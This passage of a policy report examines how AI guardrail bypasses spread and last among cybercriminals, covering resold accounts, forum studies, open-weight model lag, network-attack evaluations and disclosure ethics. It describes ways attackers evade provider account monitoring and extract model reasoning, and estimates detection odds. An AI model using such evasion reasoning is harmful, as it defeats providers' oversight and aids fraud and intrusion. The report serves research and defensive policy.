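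Guardrails exist mainly to prevent harms other than model copying. The networks also have other customers, and Anthropic's September report describes some of them. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could serve either medicine or weapons, and Claude's filters didn't block the drafting. A Chinese company used resold access to run more than 4,700 invented characters that talked to at least 25,000 people on dating apps in two weeks. The report covers only operations that Anthropic says it disrupted, so it can't show how many others Anthropic missed.

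Shared accounts also weaken the account monitoring that Brown and colleagues proposed, which worked less well when harmful requests made up a smaller share of an attacker's traffic. If a dozen customers share one account, a single attacker's requests are a small part of its traffic, and the account no longer corresponds to one person. A reseller can also spread that attacker's requests over many accounts. Once the provider recognises the network, it can ban all the reseller's accounts, but it then has to find the replacements.

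### What membership gives each side

A newcomer who joins one of these communities can search other people's posts instead of finding a bypass himself. He gets many prompts that don't work, comments on which ones do, and the names of people who sell accounts. He can also lose money. Nearly half of the resold models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed the identity check, and buyers of bypass prompts on Telegram have few of the formal ratings that older criminal forums use to expose cheats. Joining probably helps most if he needs only one success and has an evening to waste.

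Skilled groups seem to depend less on public posts. One of the developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude ran more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique, to find which would extract the model's reasoning. Most failed, and the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A group willing to run this many tests doesn't need Discord posts to learn what works, although it may still need resellers for its accounts.

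Membership also exposes people to detection. Storm-2139's customers relied on sellers whose channels Microsoft was reading and whose colleagues were willing to inform on them. A larger group is more useful to a newcomer but also more likely to include somebody who works for a provider.

An AI provider's employee who joins a public group can copy a new bypass within minutes, test it on the company's models, add it to a filter's training data, and search past traffic for earlier uses. Few other defenders can do all of this. Independent testers can only collect bypasses and report them. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to five organisations, and by the time they submitted their paper, one had acknowledged the report and another was investigating. Gasmi and colleagues planned to notify providers of any prompt that scored 80 or more for risk, but none came close. A security worker can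 learn which services criminals are discussing but can't change someone else's model.

Private conversations are harder to watch than public groups, but they can sometimes be observed, and Stevens reports bypass activity in direct messages too. Defenders may have to offer something in return for entry to a closed group, which raises ethical problems that don't trouble the other members. A quiet forum is also hard to interpret, because the guardrails may be holding or people may have moved their conversations elsewhere. Defenders can join a group of 10,000 on the day it opens, but five friends sharing a bypass probably won't let them in, and the most likely place to notice those friends is the provider's own traffic.

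## Whether bypasses last and add to harm

Members of criminal forums complain when a bypass stops working, and their complaints are the best public evidence on how long bypasses last. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) read thousands of forum threads to learn how members use AI models. The threads came from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university group whose archive holds more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels.

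The title refers to two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", one person with AI agents could run the kind of criminal business that now needs a gang. In "vibercrime", existing cybercriminals use chatbots as coding assistants, and their business stays much the same. The researchers found a good deal of vibercrime but only traces of the stand-alone complex.

### What the Cambridge researchers read

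The researchers searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. This count is much too high as a measure of how much forum members talk about AI, because words like "model" also appear in posts on other subjects. When the researchers had a language model sort the threads, it put 97.3 percent outside its categories for AI-assisted coding and hacking.

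Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics. The remaining 2,603 were the threads the language model had labelled as about AI-assisted coding, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's selection alone would have been "wholly misleading" because it left out uses that were far more common in the other samples. One of the two researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

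Their conclusions are the judgements of two well-informed readers. They estimate how long bypasses usually last from many complaints, and nobody has timed the bypasses directly.

### A few days or a week

According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members had some early success with bypasses, but after late 2024 many grew frustrated. New bypasses became harder to find, and the ones they found usually worked for a few days or a week. Many members thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put weaker safeguards on its models than US companies did.

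These lifetimes are for bypasses that people discussed openly, and private ones may last much longer. But some of the bypasses that members said had stopped working may never have worked.

In Shen and colleagues' collection from 2023, people kept posting small clusters of similar prompts for 42 days, whether or not the prompts still worked. Comparing that figure with these few days therefore doesn't prove that lifetimes fell.

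A bypass's short life also matters less if the next one is easy to find. Suppose a bypass lasts five days on average. An attacker who needs half a day to find another has a working one about 91 percent of the time. That falls to 50 percent if the search takes five days and to 20 percent if it takes 20 days. A fraudster who sends letters in batches could manage with a working bypass half the time, but someone in the middle of an intrusion might lose access to the model when they need it most.

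Hughes and colleagues think guardrails are effective because they make attackers do extra work. They compare guardrails to police campaigns against criminal services that soon reappear under another name. These campaigns raise costs and keep the services from growing, even though they look futile. On this view, a provider doesn't have to stop every bypass, as long as each one takes attackers more time than the crime is worth to them.

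### What unguarded models did for beginners

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the big forums advertised "dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had no guardrails and often had extra training in crime. The press and security companies gave these products a lot of attention, but Hughes and colleagues found little sign that anyone got much use out of them. They also found no significant evidence that beginners had built working tools with them. The threads consisted mostly of requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the code didn't work unless an expert guided the model.

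People who claimed to have made one well-known product took it off the market and admitted that it was just a chatbot without restrictions. They wrote that it ran on a small open-weight model and that anyone could do as well or better with a published bypass for ChatGPT.

Beginners made no progress with dark AI products, even though these had few or no guardrails. This complicates the conclusion that guardrails are what hold beginners back.

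The researchers suggest other obstacles. Most everyday cybercrime relies on scripts and templates that others wrote long ago, so writing code is seldom the hard part. Administration, customer service and getting the money out take more effort. Forum members who already knew how to program could spot a model's mistakes, but beginners couldn't. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

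If that explains everything, a bypass adds very little to what a beginner can do, so guardrails prevent very little. But dark AI products may have failed because the models underneath were weak, and a leading model without guardrails would then have helped beginners much more. Forum posts aren't enough to tell which is true, since few members seem to have kept access to a leading model without guardrails for more than a week.

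AI made more difference to spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, which people were already automating as much as they could. Much of this work requires no bypass, because a request for a blog post or a friendly message looks harmless. The schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers complained that victims had become warier and that some were turning to chatbots for company instead.

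Guardrails seem to have mattered most for sexual images of real people who had not consented. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture and $75 for 90 of them. Such a market suggests that most buyers couldn't easily make the pictures themselves. In early 2026 the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let ordinary users make such images with very few restrictions, which led to a public scandal and calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a guardrail that specialists can get around may still prevent a great deal of abuse by everyone else. They suggest tracking the prices of such services as a rough measure of how well guardrails work, though prices can also fall because sellers have found a cheaper model.

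### What silence on a forum means

Much of the case that AI has changed cybercrime little depends on what forum members don't discuss. Hughes and colleagues argue that if someone had found a reliable way to commit more crime with AI, other members would soon be selling tools and guides for it, as they did with earlier techniques. The researchers found no such market for the technical side of cybercrime.

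Elsewhere in the same study, Hughes and colleagues interpret a decline in posts differently. Threads about writing spam articles with AI peaked early and then steadily declined, and the researchers think people may have stopped asking for advice because their methods worked. Fewer threads about a method can therefore mean that it failed or that it became routine. The researchers had read the threads and had reasons for treating the two cases differently, but a falling number of posts is weak evidence by itself.

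The study also left out organised crime groups and states, and covered only forums that anyone can join, so it misses people who talk only in closed groups. Some of the activity may also have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. A state-backed team with its own programmers has no reason to ask for a bypass on a public forum, so the finding that guardrails slow beginners down doesn't show how well they work against such a team.

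### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads since November 2022. From January, many forum members adopted Claude for coding, as software companies were also doing. They used it mainly for ordinary programming for their illegal businesses. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful, and people who finished a project often complained that they couldn't make money from it.

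Bypasses remained a major topic but became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the providers' countermeasures worked fairly well. In the spring, one member claimed to have a method that worked for most requests. Talk about evading account checks increased, and so did scams in which sellers took money for Claude access they didn't have.

These findings change our understanding of who uses AI more than our understanding of guardrails. By mid-2026, forum members who could program were probably using leading hosted models, mostly for work that needed no bypass. The researchers give no new estimate of how long bypasses last.

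Their evidence for 2026 is also weaker. They read 575 threads closely, and the language model had picked out 548 of them, or 95 percent, compared with 81 percent in the main study. The researchers had warned against relying on the model's choices alone. The sample also ended only weeks after the release of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face turned to, so it can't show what members did once they had models of that quality.

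### What providers caught

Providers can see some of the groups that forum research misses. Anthropic's best-known case is the 2025 spying campaign that Brown and colleagues cited, which the company calls GTG-1002. Claude's refusals had not stopped the attackers by the time Anthropic noticed them and banned their accounts.

How much Claude added is less clear. Anthropic reported that the group used it to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale, but Anthropic did not describe any new kind of attack. Hughes and colleagues doubt that the gain was large, citing a November 2025 article by the journalist Dan Goodin in which outside researchers questioned Anthropic's claim that the attack was 90 percent autonomous.

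RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, describes three more recent cases. In May 2026 Google described criminals who were preparing to attack many systems through a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to develop the attack code. In June Anthropic reported growing use of models to write malware and to steal passwords and data. In July OpenAI said it had disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate law enforcement.

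Google's case is the hardest to reconcile with the forums, where Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw. Both observations could be correct, since criminals who talk about such a flaw lose the advantage of knowing about it. The case still doesn't show that a guardrail failed, because the criminals could have used an open-weight model or asked a hosted one for the same help a security worker would ask for.

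Announcements like these are a poor guide to how long attackers keep their access. A provider knows when it banned an account, but access should be measured from the first harmful request, which may have come months earlier. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 also left the length of access unclear.

Providers can also report only the misuse they caught. To estimate how much they miss, investigators could collect break-ins that victims discovered themselves and that evidence linked to a hosted model, then ask the provider how many of the accounts involved it had already flagged. If it had flagged eight out of ten, the published cases would be a fairly complete record, but if it had flagged only one, they would be a small and probably unrepresentative sample, because the clumsiest attackers are the easiest to catch.

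The same bias affects comparisons between closed and open-weight models. RUSI notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. That would be true even if most criminals had switched to open-weight models, because a model running on a criminal's own computer sends no records to anyone who might publish a report.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Cisco Talos argued that attackers can do without bypasses by choosing open-weight models, in which case it hardly matters how long a bypass lasts.

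The forum members' behaviour is some evidence against this. When bypasses for hosted models became scarce, members began to share well-known ones for open-weight models, where they keep working. But they found these models slower, much less useful and demanding on hardware. In 2026 many members still wanted Claude badly enough to pay strangers for access that often turned out to be fake, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had a satisfactory substitute. However, most of these experiences predate the strongest open-weight models.

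The best measurement of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave two open-weight models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for the closed model that had done about as well.

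| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

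AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range applies to the best open-weight model at the time, since DeepSeek's model was further behind on the simulated network. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

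The guardrails on the open-weight models hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got an answer by asking again a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

Attackers who can't afford the hardware may be able to rent it. Several companies will run a customer's chosen model without adding their own refusals, and Cisco Talos recommends them to defenders. Attackers could presumably use these companies too, although they would again have accounts that a company could close.

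### What a lag of a few months is worth

If an open-weight model will offer the same help in 4 to 7 months, even a perfect guardrail on a hosted model can only delay an attacker who can run the open one. So the harm a bypass adds, at least in computer crime, is roughly the extra damage the attacker can do in those months with the hosted model instead of the best open-weight one.

A lead of a few months can matter a lot when models improve quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted.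 AISI cautions that its July results don't show whether open-weight developers will match that jump as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI reports that this model also trailed the leading US closed models.

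AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools. This works only for defenders who install fixes quickly. The hospitals in Guo and colleagues' paper took an average of 471 days to install a fix, more than twice AISI's longest estimate of the lag. Even a perfect guardrail would not delay the danger long enough for them to remove it.

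The estimate applies only to computer attacks. Biology may be different, partly because developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and found in October 2026 that it worked, but that further training might undo it. AI may also give more help in biology. AISI's first trends report found that AI models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them, according to the British government's summary, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The forum study offers no evidence on this, because the forum's members were interested in money, accounts and software.

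### Tests on a hardened network

AISI's tests of two OpenAI models in late 2026 show what an attacker might gain by bypassing the strongest models' safeguards. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong protections and no planted weaknesses. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's systems, and had to take control of the Windows computers in its research division.

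| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

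AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so these results don't show that anyone could do this with the public versions. The network also had no staff or AI system responding to alarms, and AISI disabled one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Real networks usually include cloud services, which this one lacked. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

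Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that the tests don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

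Irregular, an outside evaluator, found a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

Speed like this changes what counts as a long-lasting bypass. A 15.4-hour run would end before a provider that takes three days to respond had acted. If a bypass lasted five days and left the model's abilities intact, an attacker could complete seven such runs in a row. The few days that forum members complained about in 2025 would then be enough time for several runs.

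The provider would have many chances to notice the attack in that time, however. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. If the provider checked the traffic in blocks of 100,000 tokens and had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of recognising the attack in each block, it would have about an even chance of spotting the attack before the end. To benefit from spotting it, the provider would have to cut off the account within hours, probably without waiting for a person to review the case.

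OpenAI also made its model harder to bypass. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of bypass attempts on forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. If each attempt has an 8.5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. But an attacker also has to get past OpenAI's monitoring, which is stricter for accounts it considers high-risk. A company's tests of its own model are weaker evidence than an attack by outsiders.

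This protection ends once an open-weight model can do the same work. Haigh expects that to happen during 2027, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months. He advises companies to assume that any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they can't monitor or update them. He says this advice isn't new but has become more urgent.

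## Whether freer testing and publication would help defenders

A provider can repair a bypass within hours only if it learns about it in time. Some reports come from outside testers, whose supporters argue that contracts, bans and laws limit how many weaknesses they find. Researchers also disagree about what testers should do with the bypasses they find. Many publish them, arguing that attackers already know about them. Publishing a bypass reveals it to everyone on the same day, including the company that would otherwise have received a private report.

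### What a tester risks

Terms of service are usually the first obstacle, and in early 2024 those of leading companies forbade most such testing. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and it repeatedly locked out an artist who was testing whether it copied other people's images. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and a ban on her credit card and email address makes it hard to open a new account. A criminal who buys accounts from a reseller loses only the price of the account.

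Many researchers were nervous about testing OpenAI's models, although the company often enforced its rules loosely. Longpre and colleagues spoke only to people who went ahead with such research, so their sample may understate how many people the rules deterred.

The risk of suspension also affected which models people tested. Most outside research focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's open-weight Llama models, which researchers could run without an account. Someone who finds a bypass in a Llama model can help Meta improve only the next version.

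Testers of hosted models often can't see enough to explain what they find. When a request fails, they may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it, and the provider may change the model partway through a study. Some applicants to programmes offering deeper access never heard back, and researchers had the impression that knowing someone at the company helped. OpenAI vets its network of outside testers and decides what they work on. Some members do as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

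Testers also face legal risks. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization. In 2022 the Justice Department advised prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking. Getting a model to produce certain images can also be a crime, whatever the purpose and even if the company permits it.

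Ethics review may add further delay. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) suggest that review boards assess how far a new hacking model would spread dangerous abilities before its makers publish it. They borrow this approach from the life sciences, where it was developed for research that could also help make biological weapons. Such reviews could prevent careless releases, but they would slow careful researchers and would not apply to criminals.

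Export controls can restrict the wrong people. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to its lists. Researchers, bounty platforms and large software companies protested that the wording would hinder routine work, such as reporting a flaw to a company abroad. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the participating states later narrowed it to allow ordinary security work.

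### The copyright decision of October 2024

US copyright law seemed to pose another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing whether generative AI produces biased, sexually explicit or infringing material.

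Supporters pointed to the number of people who wanted legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) cited an open letter with more than 350 signatories, and the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) to the Copyright Office treated a long list of signatures as evidence that researchers were holding back. The signatures show that people were worried or sympathetic, but they don't measure how many tests researchers gave up.

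Opponents called the proposed exemption too broad and premature, and said its supporters hadn't shown which technical measures they needed to circumvent. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, sided with the researchers. It thought section 1201 would not apply to most of their work but might cover some prompts, and it accepted that the law was discouraging research.

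The Librarian refused the exemption, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Register of Copyrights had concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from copyright law would not solve them. It would not, for example, have reopened a tester's closed account. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the refusal was not a judgement on the merits of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian urged Congress to take up the question.

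Testers still gained something from the refusal. The Copyright Office concluded that three common practices do not by themselves violate section 1201: using bypass prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. Geiger and Chopra explain in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that testers can now cite this reasoning if a company threatens them under that section. But without an exemption, someone who breaks encryption to study bias in a model probably still violates section 1201. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also still applies.

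The next round has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the new petitions into ten classes in October 2026 and set 7 December as the deadline for the first comments (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The current exemptions run until October 2027, so anyone who needs a new one will probably have to wait until then.

### Promises not to ban or sue

If the main obstacle is the company's control of its platform, the company can remove much of that obstacle by making a promise. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises, a legal safe harbour and a technical one.

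Under the legal version, a company promises not to sue anyone who follows its published rules for reporting weaknesses. It treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sues a researcher, the company confirms that she acted in good faith. In return, she tests only the systems the rules cover, leaves other people's data alone, promptly reports what she finds, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

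Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith, because Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves. A court would look at what the person did instead of who she was. On this argument, a safe harbour would protect lawful testing but not a fraudster who called himself a researcher, because he would have broken the law and the rules.

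The argument works less well for account bans. A court can examine the facts a year later, but a provider that sees someone extracting dangerous answers has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut off access. If it waits to find out who the person is, an attacker posing as a tester also keeps access in the meantime.

The technical safe harbour is meant to deal with this problem. A university or non-profit could vet researchers in advance, give them access under its own credentials and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could suspend accounts first, offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. Vetting helps people at well-known institutions more than hobbyists, and an appeal leaves the tester locked out until somebody reads it. Both still let the provider close suspicious accounts quickly.

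In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of specialists in software security, machine learning and law published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They added a standard form for reporting flaws and a system for passing reports to every company whose models might share the weakness.

### What companies had adopted by late 2026

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the researchers found the limits of these terms unclear. Most companies' promises at that time covered only traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Klyman and colleagues argued that companies had also failed to keep their 2023 pledge to the White House to encourage outside testing.

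The clearest change came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, published standard terms for AI research. Organisations that adopt them promise to treat good-faith research as authorized, not to sue over it, to partly relax their terms of service and to support researchers whom others sue. These terms are close to the legal safe harbour, but HackerOne's announcement didn't include a way for people who lose their accounts to appeal.

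HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also protects research only if it concerns a system that the company owns or controls and the tester reports it while the programme is active. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model can authorize tests of the chatbot, but it presumably can't waive the model provider's terms.

Good faith is also harder to define for AI. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page tells security researchers to ask first about borderline conduct and, in a dispute, to look to common best practice. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practice, but in 2024 people who test AI guardrails still disagreed about basic matters such as when to warn a company before publishing.

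Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises the 2024 proposal for lawmakers and urges them to make a safe harbour a priority. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise more easily than it can take away a right granted by Congress.

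Bounty programmes offer testers money as well as permission, often in exchange for some control over what they may say. OpenAI invites anyone acting in good faith to report security flaws. In 2025 it also offered $25,000 for a universal bypass of its biology guardrails, but participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell outsiders about a flaw without notice from the company. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Even if that is true, the company still has a good deal of control over when its customers hear about a weakness.

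### "Attackers already know"

Papers that describe a new bypass usually discuss the ethics of publishing it, and many argue that publication does little harm because attackers already know the method or would soon find it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) defended publishing an automated method in full, arguing that it was simple to implement, that similar techniques had already appeared and that any determined team would discover it. Before publishing, they told the companies whose models they had attacked.

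The argument that attackers already know a bypass is often true of some attackers, but these may be five people in a private chat or thousands of people who read the news. Members of the Discord groups behind the "Anarchy" prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection knew those prompts in the months before they spread. A researcher who published the prompts then could truthfully have written that attackers already knew them, although most people who wanted a bypass did not.

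A paper can also help attackers even if it contains nothing new. Happe and colleagues warn that even a minor, unoriginal improvement can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper, because defenders already have fewer resources. A well-documented program that runs a known bypass automatically might attract people who could never have used the original description. They also argue that AI agents have sharply lowered the skill needed to use offensive tools, which would let more people act on a published method.

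### The older argument about software flaws

Computer security researchers argued about whether to publish flaws long before chatbots existed. Supporters of full disclosure published flaws to force software makers to fix them. Software makers preferred researchers to report flaws privately and publish them after the fix.

Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws was worthwhile in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Announcing a repair alerts attackers too, as Guo and colleagues also noted. Rescorla argued that this harm is justified only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if finding flaws gradually reduces the number left. Rescorla examined records of published flaws and found no clear evidence that this number was shrinking. The data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery over long periods.

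Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, released over seven and a half years. People reported fewer and fewer flaws in the original code, which suggests that the supply of flaws does shrink over time. The decline was slow, though, and the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

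About 61 percent of OpenBSD's code had not changed since before the study began, so a repair made in the first year still protected users in the last. AI models lack this advantage because a provider may replace one within months. The provider can train the next model on old bypasses, but the UK AI Security Institute still found new universal bypasses when it tested GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.5.

The other half of Rescorla's question is how often attackers would find the same flaw anyway. Two studies from 2017 gave very different answers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, examined more than 200 previously secret attack tools and estimated that outsiders independently discover about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than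 4,300 reported flaws in browsers and other widely used software and estimated that 15 to 20 percent are rediscovered within a year.

Both findings could be right for the flaws each covered. RAND studied flaws that a private group had kept secret, a sample that probably favoured ones that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues counted flaws in products that many people search at once, some of them for a reward. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of two browsers, points out that a flaw stays available for others to find until the maker repairs it. It also concludes that flaws in versions still under development are easier to find, so early testing tends to remove the easy ones before release.

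Many people search popular AI models for weaknesses, as they do the browsers. The rediscovery rate for bypasses might therefore be higher than RAND's figure, but neither study measured bypasses. A high rate would be a reason to repair the weakness, but not by itself a reason to publish it before the repair.

### An illustrative model of exposure

A simple calculation can show what "attackers already know" leaves out. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance that attackers already know a bypass, *n*₀ the number who use it if they do, and *n*₁ the number who would use it after publication. The provider repairs it after *T* days if the tester stays silent, *t* days if she publishes and *t*′ days if she reports it privately. Exposure is the number of users multiplied by the number of days they can use the bypass:

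- Silence: *p* × *n*₀ × *T*
- Publication: *n*₁ × *t*
- Private report: *p* × *n*₀ × *t*′

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that 20 attackers already use the bypass, and that 500 people would use it after publication. The provider would take 180 days to find and repair it alone, but only 7 days to repair it after publication or 14 days after a private report. The expected exposure is then 0.8 × 20 × 180 = 2,880 user-days if nobody discloses the bypass, 500 × 7 = 3,500 if it is published and 0.8 × 20 × 14 = 224 if it is reported privately.

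Publication does worse than silence here even though attackers probably already know about the bypass and the provider repairs it 26 times as fast. The table gives the results for other values of *p*, the chance that attackers know today. The two lowest values are RAND's estimate and the top of Herr and colleagues' range. Both are rough stand-ins, because a yearly rediscovery rate is not quite the same as *p*.

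| Chance that attackers already know | Silence | Publication | Private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 205 | 3,500 | 16 |
| 20% | 720 | 3,500 | 56 |
| 80% | 2,880 | 3,500 | 224 |
| 100% | 3,600 | 3,500 | 280 |

Even if attackers certainly know about the bypass, publishing it results in only 100 fewer user-days of exposure than silence, and more than 12 times as much exposure as a private report. An ethics statement that shows only that attackers know about the bypass therefore establishes only one of the six numbers involved. It also compares publication with silence, when the tester could have reported the bypass privately.

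The result depends heavily on how many people would use the published version. If a paper attracted 100 users instead of 500, publication would cause 700 user-days of exposure, far less than silence but still about three times as much as a private report. The model also treats all users alike, although the 20 who found the bypass first may be much more dangerous than those who arrive later. With the original numbers, publication causes less harm than silence if each early user does more than about 1.2 times as much harm per day as a newcomer. It causes less harm than a private report only if that ratio is above about 30, because publication lets in nearly 500 newcomers while cutting the early users' time from 14 days to 7.

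### When a provider ignores the report or keeps it secret

A private report helps only if the provider acts on it. If the provider ignores the report and takes the full 180 days, exposure is 2,880, the same as with silence. This isn't a remote possibility, since three of the five organisations that Shen and colleagues contacted had not responded when the paper was submitted. Full disclosure began as a response to software makers who ignored private reports.

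The 90 days in Longpre and colleagues' rules would serve as a publication deadline, which puts pressure on the provider. Suppose a provider would otherwise leave a bypass unrepaired for 180 days. If the deadline makes it repair the bypass on day 90, exposure falls from 2,880 to 1,440. If it still does nothing and the tester publishes, exposure rises to 1,440 + 3,500 = 4,940. The deadline reduces exposure on average only if more than about 59 percent of such providers meet it. A tester who expects a provider to ignore the deadline might do better to tell a regulator or a government testing institute.

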